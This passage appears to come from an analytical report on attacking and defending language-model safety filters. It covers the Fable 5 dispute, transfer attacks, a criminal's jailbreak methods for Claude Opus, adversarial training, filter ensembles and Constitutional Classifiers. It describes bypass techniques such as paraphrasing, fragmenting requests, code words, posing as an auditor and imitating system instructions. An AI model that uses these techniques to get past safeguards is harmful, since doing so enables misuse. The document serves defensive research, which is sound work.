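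Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak and argued that it did not justify recalling a model. Outside testers, including the US and UK governments, had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours, and none had found a universal jailbreak. The company said the flaws found in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

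On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything, arguing that defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and test the repair.

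The government published much less of its reasoning. Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials said Amazon had raised the problem and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

The order's legal basis was also in doubt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used a rule that lets it notify a single company, by confidential letter, that it needs an export licence. The rule it cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, whereas the order covered foreign nationals everywhere. The essay also questions whether someone who only sends prompts and reads answers has received an "export", since they never see the model. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter to Commerce that treats the order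 as a significant new use of export controls. A senior Commerce official later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, it withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the withdrawal followed a review of the national security concerns. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, with the new filter that Anthropic had trained to block Amazon's technique.

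The public evidence supports Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as narrow, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from Moussouris, who received the report from Anthropic and says the company did not pay her. A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous if the one thing it unlocks is harmful enough. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks in its models, and an attacker might combine several.

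Anthropic accepts both points in its own draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published after the dispute. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Raters can then raise the result if a narrow technique produces one very dangerous output, or if it becomes worse when combined with other findings. But if the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the rating is 0 however broad the technique is. By that standard, the fact that eight models reproduced the exploit is a better defence of Fable 5 than the narrowness of the jailbreak.

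The scale could underrate automated attacks. Anthropic's first outline of it gave a low ease-of-use score to a jailbreak that needed skilled prompting and many retries. Retries are tedious for a person, but software can make thousands without help. The later draft refers to human effort and skill, which is a better measure as long as raters don't count the software's retries as effort.

### Carrying a success to another model

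Transfer would let an attacker develop texts against a model on their own computer and send only the successful ones to the real target. The company would not see the practice attempts, and keeping its filter private would not prevent them.

Zou, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a paper that Willison brought up again during the Fable dispute. They used small open models called Vicuna to develop strings of gibberish that defeat refusal training, then added the strings to requests for commercial models. By trying several strings, they got GPT-3.5 to comply with most of the test requests, but Claude 2 complied with only about 2%. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why the strings worked so much better on an OpenAI model.

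The result for Claude 2 shows why a low transfer rate is only partly reassuring, even though the models tested are now old and a perplexity filter can catch gibberish. Suppose an attacker develops texts in private, 2% of them work on the live service, and each succeeds or fails independently. The attacker then needs about 150 live attempts for a 95% chance of success. Without developing texts in private first, at *p* = 0.001, the attacker would need about 3,000.

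Fluent text can also transfer between models, though very unevenly. The handwritten poems in the study by Bisconti and colleagues always worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and never on GPT-5 nano. The researchers did not first select poems that had worked on one model, so the study does not quite measure transfer, but it does show that success on one model can be a poor guide to success on another.

Practising on one model may be a better guide to which requests will be easy on another, because largely the same requests were hard to get through on most models in the *Best-of-N* experiments. The number of attempts a given request needed still varied substantially between models. The difficulty rankings for two models also agreed less well, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, when one of them used circuit breaking, a defence that interferes with a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful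 content. An attacker who practises on a model with one kind of safeguard may therefore learn less about a target with another kind.

During the Fable dispute, Anthropic tested eight other models and found that they could do the same work, which measures what an attacker gains from jailbreaking Fable 5. The test did not measure transfer, meaning whether a method for getting past Fable's filter would also get past another company's.

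### Whether the answers are any use

The science test by Cunningham and colleagues shows how much a disguise can reduce the accuracy of the answers an attacker gets. Under the more damaging of their two attacks, Claude Opus 4 scored 32.3%. If each question had four possible answers, as is common in such tests, that is only slightly better than the 25% expected from random guessing.

The loss grows when a task has several steps. Suppose a project needs five correct answers in a row, each as hard to get as one on this test, and the attacker cannot tell which answers are wrong.

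| Condition | One answer correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 74.2% | 22% |
| Milder loss under attack | 49% | 2.8% |
| Greater loss under attack | 32.3% | 0.4% |

An expert could spot some of the errors and ask again, so the last column understates the chances of an attacker who already knows the field. But such an attacker also needs the model less. Anthropic's draft scale reflects this by lowering the score for capability gain when only some of a jailbreak's outputs work and picking them out takes expertise.

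These figures don't apply directly to rephrasing attacks, which usually disguise a request more lightly. A fair test would reword questions with known answers in the styles attackers use and compare the scores.

The quality of the answers also affects how much protection the new Fable 5 filter gives. The filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. If each new wording had a full 1% chance of getting through, software would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. But Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help a cyberattacker. If that is true of all of them, an attacker who got past the filter after 300 attempts would still have nothing useful.

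### A jailbreak for sale

Someone who sells a jailbreak needs it to keep working for other people. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on one such seller, a Russian-speaking cybercriminal who goes by Trim. The account comes from Cato CTRL, the research unit of the security company Cato Networks, which followed Trim's posts on a Russian-language forum.

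On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial with six methods for bypassing the safeguards on Claude Opus models. By 21 June, Trim was advertising a product called AI Pentest Checker, which scans websites for weaknesses and writes a report in under ten minutes. It used jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 to work on the most serious flaws and another company's model, GLM-5, to write the reports. Trim said the key for accessing Claude had cost $4 from a reseller on Telegram, and offered free access to the first 50 testers.

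Trim claimed that one of the methods worked in 90% of attempts. That would make it far more dependable than the texts in the *Best-of-N* experiments, but the figure comes from a seller and no published test supports it. Even Trim did not expect the methods to work every time, since the tutorial also recommended other companies' models for cases where Claude still refused. A criminal who can switch models so easily does not need a jailbreak that transfers.

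It is also unclear how much Claude added. The product included 14 conventional scanning tools, which can find many weaknesses without a language model. Mascellino does not report any independent test of the product's results or any attack carried out with it.

The published account contains no evidence that automated rewording played a part. Trim's methods included posing as a professional auditor before making the harmful request, and sending a softened version of a request that Claude had refused. The second is a small-scale rephrasing attack, but Mascellino describes a user doing this in a chat session, with no software generating or selecting the new wordings. Trim did automate the scanning of websites, using instructions that already worked.

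## Training a filter on adversarial rewordings

When a jailbreak becomes known, a company can add it to its filter's training examples. In adversarial training, the company tries to find jailbreaks earlier by attacking its own filter, then trains the filter to block the rewordings that get through.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a filter to reduce its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. For a request with a harm score of *s*, the usual loss is

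−log(*s*) if the request is harmful, or −log(1 − *s*) if it is harmless

A harmful request that scores 0.9 therefore has a loss of 0.1, and one that scores 0.05 has a loss of 3.0.

Adversarial training replaces each request with the rewording that the filter handles worst:

minimise over *θ*: average over all requests *x* of [ maximum over *x′* in *A*(*x*) of loss(*x′*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the filter's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *A*(*x*) is the allowed set, which contains every rewording that should get the same verdict as *x*. Researchers call this a min-max objective because the company minimises a loss that the attacker wants to maximise.

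Suppose three rewordings of a harmful request score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05. Their average loss is 1.2, and ordinary training could lower it a little by raising the two scores already above the threshold. The min-max objective counts only the third rewording, which is the one an attacker would use.

A filter that kept the loss low on every rewording in *A*(*x*) would withstand any number of attempts. But the set is far too large for anyone to find the rewording with the highest loss, so the company searches for one with a high loss, trains the filter on it, and hopes that it was close to the worst.

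### One round of training

In the *DARWIN* experiment, for example, Qi and colleagues started with Qwen3Guard, an openly available filter. In each round, for each request in a batch, an attacking program wrote disguised versions until one fooled the filter or the program reached its limit. If none worked, it kept the last version.

Each disguised version kept the label of the original request, which saves labelling by hand but is correct only if the disguise preserved the intent. The researchers then retrained the filter on the disguised and original versions, weighted equally so that the filter would not get worse at plain requests. The next round began with the program looking for disguises that could beat the retrained filter.

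Stopping the search at the first rewording that fools the filter saves time, but the filter then trains on that rewording, which may not be the strongest attack available.

Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of the harmful requests in HarmBench as written. When the attacking program was allowed up to 60 attempts per request, it got 99.7% of them past the filter, and needed fewer than three attempts on average. The 99.7% figure depends on how well the researchers could tell whether a rewording had kept the original intent, but even with a large error there, the filter would still have caught far fewer requests under attack than as written.

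### Why the allowed set is hard to define

Researchers developed the min-max method on images, where the allowed set is easy to define. It can contain every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most a small amount *ε*. Nobody can see such a change, so a picture labelled "cat" still shows a cat. Pixel values also vary smoothly, so a program can calculate which small change increases the loss fastest.

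For text, counting changed letters or words is a poor way to decide what belongs in *A*(*x*). Changing "out of" to "into" in "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" makes it a very different question. The story about a hotel cleaner and a trainee shares hardly any words with the original, yet it may be a request for exactly the same thing. The set has to depend on meaning, which a person or an automated system has to judge.

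A training set that is too narrow omits the disguises that attackers use, while one that is too wide includes rewordings that have lost the harmful request, which teaches the filter to block harmless text. Bad labels can also teach it to allow harmful text. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a program for generating attacks also produced supposedly harmless examples that were very close to the forbidden topics. These examples made the training data noisier, so the researchers did not use the program's output to train a later filter.

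In their evaluations, the same researchers checked whether each reworded request kept its meaning by giving it to a model without safeguards and comparing the answer with the answer to the original request. They discarded the rewording if the two answers didn't overlap enough. This test measures what an attacker cares about, but it requires a full answer for every rewording, and it rejects any that confuse that particular model.

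Developers can also train the filter by making small changes to the numbers that represent words inside it, rather than to the words themselves. This makes the allowed changes simple to define and the adversarial ones easy to calculate. But most of the resulting inputs don't correspond to any sentence a person could type, so training on them only indirectly prepares the filter for real rewordings.

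### Fixed collections and live searches

The approach that needs the fewest resources is to collect attacks once and train on them. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a version of this for refusal training. It treats a jailbreak as a "failure of invariance", because the rewording changes the model's response but not the intent of the request. The researchers paired 100 harmful requests with existing jailbroken versions and trained the model to refuse each jailbreak as it would refuse the plain request.

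Training a filter on adversarial rewordings requires only pairs of examples, not a definition of the whole allowed set. The researchers tested this method on 100 other requests in the same format. That test can show whether the training carries over to new requests, but it provides much less evidence about new ways of disguising them.

Nasr and colleagues used attacks disguised in new ways in their adaptive tests, and three of the defences they broke rely on training with attack examples.

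| Defence | What it should prevent | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Injected text that makes the model print a set phrase | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Injected instructions in office tasks | 96%, up from 2% with fixed attacks |

Most of the successful attacks imitated system-level instructions, the kind a developer gives a model. Training had evidently not prepared the defences for such attacks.

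Nasr and colleagues conclude from earlier work on images that training gave meaningful robustness only when the program searched for new attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack it had searched for. Their own results support the first point for text, with two reservations. First, all three defences train the model itself instead of a separate filter. Second, the researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much more of it each defence made an attack require, so a defence that failed 100% of the time may still have increased the computing power needed.

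Qi and colleagues compared the two approaches for a filter, using the same number of training examples for each. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that each filter caught across nine benchmarks.

| Source of the training attacks | Caught |
|---|---|
| A fixed collection, written in advance | 89.6% |
| Written during training, from 100 fixed types of disguise | 90.3% |
| Written during training, from 200 fixed types of disguise | 92.5% |
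| New types added during training, without feedback from the filter | 91.7% |
| New types added during training, with feedback from the filter | 95.0% |

The live search with feedback roughly halved the share of missed requests, from 10.4% to 5.0%. But all nine benchmarks are themselves fixed lists, and Qwen3Guard's results on HarmBench show that such lists can reveal little.

In a harder test, the researchers used families of attack they had kept out of training. These succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the filter and still succeeded 26% of the time against the final one. By comparison, a filter trained throughout with the same 50 disguises let 49% through, so searching during training clearly helps with unfamiliar attacks.

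A live search can also be too narrow. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that many methods look for attacks that make a model produce one fixed harmful answer, so the attacks are less varied than real jailbreaks. Their own method, which trains the model itself rather than a filter, drops the fixed target. They report that it draws out more varied harmful behaviour and improves resistance to jailbreaks.

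### Filters built from written rules

For its first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic generated most of the training data from a list of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules describe both forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry.

A model without refusal training wrote requests covering the rules, together with harmful and harmless answers. Software then varied them by translating or paraphrasing them, wrapping them in known jailbreaks, or combining these methods. For some versions of the filters, a model also wrote new attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. The researchers added ordinary harmless requests from contractors.

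This falls somewhere between a fixed collection and a live search. The software could produce any number of new examples, and the researchers changed the data when they noticed a weakness, but the rules and the known techniques determined most of the variety. At the same limit on false positives, the filters generally caught more attacks as the researchers added kinds of variation, used more training data and made the filters larger.

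To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 actively took part. They had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. For most of the programme, participants could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. The researchers estimate they spent at least 3,000 hours on it.

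None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained more than five answers, and the best participant reached six by combining reports. Four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, and more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest.

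The two most common methods in the most successful reports were paraphrasing a harmful question until it looked innocent and eliciting very long answers, which score higher by covering more material. Anthropic's researchers argue that both methods mainly exploited the grading, and that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than the unguarded model's. That is plausible, because a paraphrase can remove the harmful part of a question and still get an answer full of relevant chemistry. If they are right, the test doesn't measure exactly how well the filters resisted rewording.

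The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website, which was a far more serious drawback. Anthropic then built two versions that were more practical, and tested each one differently.

| Version | How Anthropic tested it | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | People adapted their attacks to it for over 3,000 hours | About 44% |
| Improved version for the same subjects | Replayed a sample of those people's requests | About 1.74% |
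| Version for chemical weapons only | Automated attacks prepared in advance | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |

The third version blocked over 95% of the prepared attacks, including kinds that were absent from its training data. Without filters, the model refused only 14%. However, the attackers had no chance to adapt to either of the practical versions, so the best evidence of resistance to a determined attacker comes from the prototype, which was too strict to use.

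### How a small test exaggerates the gain

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured how much the apparent benefit of adversarial training depends on the attacker's budget. They studied models that rank search results or grade chatbots' answers. Like safety filters, these models give each text a score, which an attacker can change by editing the text. Success is easy to check without a judge model, because the attacker succeeds if, for example, an irrelevant page comes top of the search results or a bad answer outscores a good one.

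One training method made crude edits to a text, such as misspellings and swapped words, and penalised the model if the edited text scored higher than the original. The attacking program made the same kinds of edit, but kept the best versions at each step and edited them again. The table shows the attacking program's success rate against a search model.

| Most texts the attacker could score | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
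|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 72% | 9% |
| About 131,000 | 99.7% | 78% |

(The first column multiplies the number of candidates at each step by the maximum number of steps.)

In the smaller test, training cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 9%. With 16 times the budget, the same attack beat the same trained model more than three quarters of the time. Training still made the attack about four times as long in the larger test, raising the average number of edits from 63 to 263, with each failed search counted as 512. That is useful, but the smaller test alone suggests a much larger benefit.

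The benefit was also fairly specific to the type of attack. For models that grade chatbots' answers, training on crude edits reduced the success rate of crude edits from 93% to 67%. The attack in the study that was closest to rewording replaced words with alternatives that a language model rated as plausible in context, and its success rate fell only from 99% to 96%. Combining four training methods left its success rate at 97%, although the average number of edits it needed rose from 49 to 83.

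Tamber and colleagues also trained models to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. This improved robustness so little that they left it out of the combined method. None of their attacks rewrote a whole text, however, so the result doesn't show that paraphrase training fails against rephrasing attacks. Their training also used whatever paraphrase the software produced instead of searching for one that fooled the model, so it was closer to ordinary averaging than to the min-max objective.

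### Retraining after an attack appears

No training set will cover every disguise, so a company also needs to respond quickly to new ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from a single successful example. For each of six kinds of jailbreak, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of one example, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained an open filter, Llama Guard 2, on the imitations and ordinary harmless requests.

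The average success rate of new attacks of the same six kinds fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants the filter had not seen, such as a different code or an added layer of misspelling, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Much of the reduction came from training on the imitations. Across both groups of attacks, the success rate was 12% when the filter trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it also trained on all the imitations.

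Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, because the researchers reset the threshold after retraining. This result makes the method look slightly better than it is, since the harmless requests in training and testing came from the same public collection of chats.

The gap between 240 and 15 matters most for automated attacks, because an attacker who notices that a method has stopped working can have software modify it, and the modified version will do better than the original. Peng and colleagues chose their variants in advance and did not let an attacker search against the retrained filter, so a real attacker might do better still. They also assume that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They warn that quick retraining is not enough on its own when a single answer could cause great harm, because the company can learn from an attack only after it has worked.

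Filters need regular retraining even without a sudden new attack. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a detector trained on one month of labelled data got steadily worse over the next nine months as jailbreaks changed. Labelling new data by hand every week would be expensive, so the researchers had the detector label new requests itself and regularly retrained it on those labels. The retrained detector kept up because the jailbreaks changed slowly.

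An automated attacker can change its style of rewording in minutes, and self-labelling could then make the filter worse. If the filter confidently scores a harmful request in the new style as harmless, it will label the request harmless and then train on that error. A company that relies on self-labelling still needs people, or a stronger model, to check some of the requests that the filter lets through.

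### What a lower success rate buys

Suppose adversarial training cuts the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 1% to 0.01%. By the 3/*p* rule, an attacker then needs about 30,000 attempts instead of 300. That makes an attack harder but not impossible, and an attacker who can learn from the filter's responses will need fewer attempts.

Uneven training is a bigger problem. Suppose that an attacker has ten styles of rewording, each with a 1% chance of success, and that training reduces the chance to 0.01% for nine of them but misses the tenth. If the attacker uses all ten equally, the average chance is

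(9 × 0.01% + 1%) / 10 = 0.109%

and 3/*p* is about 2,750 attempts, less than a tenth of the 30,000 that the company might have expected. Once the attacker works out which style succeeds, the figure falls back to 300. The poor transfer between attacks in the experiments by Tamber and colleagues suggests that gaps of this kind are common. One neglected style can undo most of the benefit of training on the other nine, and for that reason a company should care more about the worst style in its tests than about the average.

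### The cost in harmless requests

Training a filter on attacks tends to make it block more harmless text as well as more harmful text, because it can learn to associate the harmless words in the harmful examples with harm.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this for refusal training in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. One of their harmful examples is a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as customers. Most of that request is innocent, including "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused fewer than 4% of these cleaned-up versions before training, and all of them after training on harmful requests alone.

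The usual remedy is to add harmless requests to the training data. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general-purpose harmless requests with 248 that they had made from the harmful requests by this method. The averages in the table come from their results for each benchmark.

| Result for the Llama model | 22,000 general requests | 248 matched requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, average of five benchmarks | 90% | 29% |
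| School maths problems refused | 96% | 1% |
| Harmful requests not refused, average of three benchmarks | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The comparison starts from a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems, which is an unusually bad baseline. Even so, training on the matched requests worked far better with about a ninetieth of the data. Harmless examples seem to help most when they closely resemble the harmful ones and differ only in what makes those harmful.

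When Qi and colleagues trained their filter without any harmless requests, it passed only 25% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This rose to 59% when they added plainly worded harmless requests to the training data, and to 80% when they disguised those requests in the same ways as the harmful ones. The versions that blocked more harmless requests also caught more attacks, probably because they blocked more requests of every kind.

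Anthropic found that rules about permitted topics improved security as well as convenience. At the same limit on false positives, including data from those rules made the filters over 40% better at catching attacks, probably because a filter that recognises harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without blocking too much of it.

A low average can hide higher refusal rates for some users. The chemical-weapons filters added only 0.38 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but they blocked 3.4% of users' ordinary chemistry questions, on top of the 3.6% that the model refused by itself. On graduate-level chemistry questions, their false-positive rate was 26%. Larger filters made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that some of the mistakes came from a limited understanding of chemistry.

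Reducing refusals can also undo some of the security gained from training. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 0.5% to 4.4%. For a single attempt, that is a small increase in risk in return for a usable model, but the rate is almost nine times higher. If the chance of success on each reworded attempt rose in the same proportion, an attacker would need only about a ninth as many attempts.

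## Combining several filters

A company that cannot train one filter to catch every style of rewording can run several, hoping that the others will catch a rewording that one misses. A set of filters whose verdicts are combined into one is called an ensemble. How much protection it adds depends on the rule for combining the verdicts and on how often the filters make the same mistake.

### Rules for combining verdicts

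The strictest rule blocks a request if any filter flags it, and a majority vote blocks it if more than half of them do. A third rule averages the filters' scores and compares the result with a single threshold. In a cascade, a filter that needs little compute checks every request and passes suspicious ones to a filter that needs more, which makes the decision.

Suppose that three filters each miss 5% of the rewordings of a harmful request and wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent and any flag blocks the request, a rewording gets through only when all three filters miss it:

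0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

By the 3/*p* rule, the attacker then needs about 24,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success, compared with about 60 against one filter. Under a majority vote, a rewording gets through if two or three filters miss it:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or 0.725%

| Rule | Harmful rewordings missed | Attempts for a 95% chance | Harmless requests blocked |
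|---|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 5% | about 60 | 1% |
| Block if any of the three flags it | 0.0125% | about 24,000 | 3.0% |
| Block if at least two flag it | 0.725% | about 410 | 0.03% |
| Block only if all three flag it | 14.3% | about 20 | 0.0001% |

When a system blocks every request that at least one filter flags, the filters' false-positive rates nearly add up if their errors are independent. Three filters that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests would together block 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, of them. On a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, that means 297,000 wrongful blocks instead of the 100,000 from a single filter. If the filters all made their mistakes on the same requests, the rate would stay at 1%.

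The table makes the strict rule look better than it is, because a company that can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1% has to raise each filter's threshold until it flags about 0.33% of harmless requests. Each filter then misses more attacks. If the miss rate rises from 5% to 10%, for example, the attacker needs 3,000 attempts instead of 24,000. With a majority vote, however, each filter can flag up to 5.9% of harmless requests before the combined rate reaches 1%, so the company can lower the thresholds and catch more attacks.

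Averaging the filters' scores takes into account how confident each filter is, which a vote ignores. A harmless request that gets a high score from one filter by accident will often get a low score from another, which lowers the average. The company can then use a lower threshold for the same number of false positives.

Like the setup in the last row of the table, a cascade blocks a request only if both stages flag it. If the cheap filter misses 1% of attacks and the costly one misses 5%, the cascade misses 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%. When the second filter alone makes the final decision, adding a first stage can't catch more attacks, but it saves money. The company sets the first filter's threshold low so that it misses few attacks.

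### When filters share a blind spot

Filters trained on similar examples are likely to miss some of the same rewordings. Suppose each of the three filters still misses 5% of rewordings, but 2% of all rewordings get past all three. The attacker then needs only about 150 attempts. Against a majority vote, the attacker would need about 130, so blocking on any flag adds very little security here despite causing more false positives. With a fourth filter that missed the same 2%, the attacker would still need about 150.

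Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two filters that judge the same text:

both miss = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + *r* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the filters' miss rates and *r* is the correlation between their misses. If each filter misses 5% of rewordings and *r* is 0, 0.25% get past both. If *r* is only 0.1, 0.725% get past both, and the number of attempts needed falls from about 1,200 to about 410. If *r* is 0.3, the number needed is about 180.

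The same researchers added seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, an old model with weak refusal training, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. Their program surrounded each request with fluent framing sentences, kept the most successful combinations and varied them. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. One safeguard, a filter built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, cut this to 3%. The other six did little or nothing by themselves.

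Of 800 prompts produced by these attacks, the strong filter blocked 786, while two of the weaker filters blocked none. The correlation between those two was 1 only because both let every prompt through. A high correlation can therefore mean that two filters are useless against a particular attack, rather than that they share a subtle flaw.

Combining the six weaker safeguards helped less than separate tests suggested. The researchers attacked four pairs directly, and no pair did better than its stronger member. In the separate tests, all six safeguards had failed on the same 47% of requests, so the researchers predicted that attacks on the full combination would succeed at that rate. The actual rate was 57%, compared with 65% for the best single safeguard of the six.

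Luck probably explains part of that ten-point gap. Two runs of the attack on the unprotected model succeeded on partly different sets of requests, with a correlation of 0.62. Given that correlation and a 74% success rate, the formula predicts that both runs would succeed on about 67% of requests. The same method would therefore predict a seven-point improvement from two safeguards that did nothing. A company can avoid this error by attacking the assembled system.

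The strong filter was also less dependable than it first appeared. It had held the first attack to a 3% success rate, but a second attack succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. In this second attack, which is the closer of the two to a rephrasing attack, a language model rewrote its own prompts. The other six safeguards had shown little ability to make up for a weakness in the strong filter.

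### How safeguards interfere with one another

Alotaibi and Ahmed also sent the system 100 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. The unprotected model refused 8% of them, and adding the strong filter raised this to 26%. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the requests were refused under at least one of them. The assembled system refused 83%, including 23 requests that had not been refused under any single safeguard.

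The extra refusals arose because some safeguards change the text instead of just judging it. One adds a safety instruction to the model's prompt, and another replaces the request with several scrambled copies. The refusal rate would be much lower for ordinary traffic, which contains far fewer borderline requests. But the full system let 2% of attacks succeed, compared with 3% for the strong filter alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

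In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar interference among defences against prompt injection. They tested 66 arrangements, mostly combinations of up to four defences, on a model doing office tasks such as sending messages and updating files. Without defences, the model completed 80% of ordinary tasks. It completed 5% with one set of four defences and 77.5% with a well-chosen pair.

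Against a fixed list of attacks, the four defences together looked slightly better than the pair, with 0% of attacks succeeding compared with 0.4%. That rate is a poor measure of security for a system that hardly does anything. When the researchers designed attacks for each combination, 8% succeeded in both cases.

The researchers traced 30 of the 38 failed ordinary tasks to interactions between the defences. In some combinations, for example, one defence paraphrased text whose exact wording another needed to approve an action. Repairing such conflicts raised the completion rate of the four-defence system from 5% to 35%, still less than half the rate of the pair. After the repairs, no attacks from the fixed list succeeded.

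### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) reports the security, compute use and live-traffic refusal rates of four successive designs. All four target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The oldest design had one filter for requests and another for answers. Attackers got past it by breaking the request into fragments or having the model answer in code words. Each filter then had only part of the evidence, and combining their results cannot help when neither the request nor the answer looks harmful by itself.

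Anthropic replaced its separate input and output filters with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and then judges it together with the answer as the model writes it. Serious jailbreaks fell from 13 in 695,000 test queries to 2 in 226,000, but the filter cost 50% more to run.

Four of the jailbreaks against the old design got the model to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one jailbreak did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

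To reduce the cost, Anthropic built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. The cost of the cascade, relative to running the second classifier on everything, is therefore

1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43

Together with newer models and other efficiencies, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the single exchange classifier. Testers found five serious jailbreaks in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as before. None of the five got the model to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would.

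According to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with "substantial effort and automated tools", but the published rate excludes them. This finding may matter more than the rate for judging automated attacks, because the bounty programme mainly measured what people could find in a limited time. The paper gives no comparable expert result for the final design.

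That final design adds a linear probe, a simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum of the protected model's activations. The model already computes these activations while writing its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger it.

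The probe also makes different mistakes from text classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the scores of the probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the small text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging two text classifiers. However, these were recorded attacks, and nobody adapted them to the combination. The researchers also chose the weights for the average on the same test set, but equal weights worked almost as well.

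In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are on a log-odds scale, log[*s*/(1 − *s*)], where *s* is a harm score between 0 and 1. On this scale, a very confident score counts for more than a mild one. If the probe gives 0.99 and the classifier 0.2, the weighted average of the log-odds converts back to 0.87, whereas the same weighted average of the original scores would be 0.63.

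| Design | Running cost, oldest = 100 | Test queries | Serious jailbreaks | Jailbreaks per thousand queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

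Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. The one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

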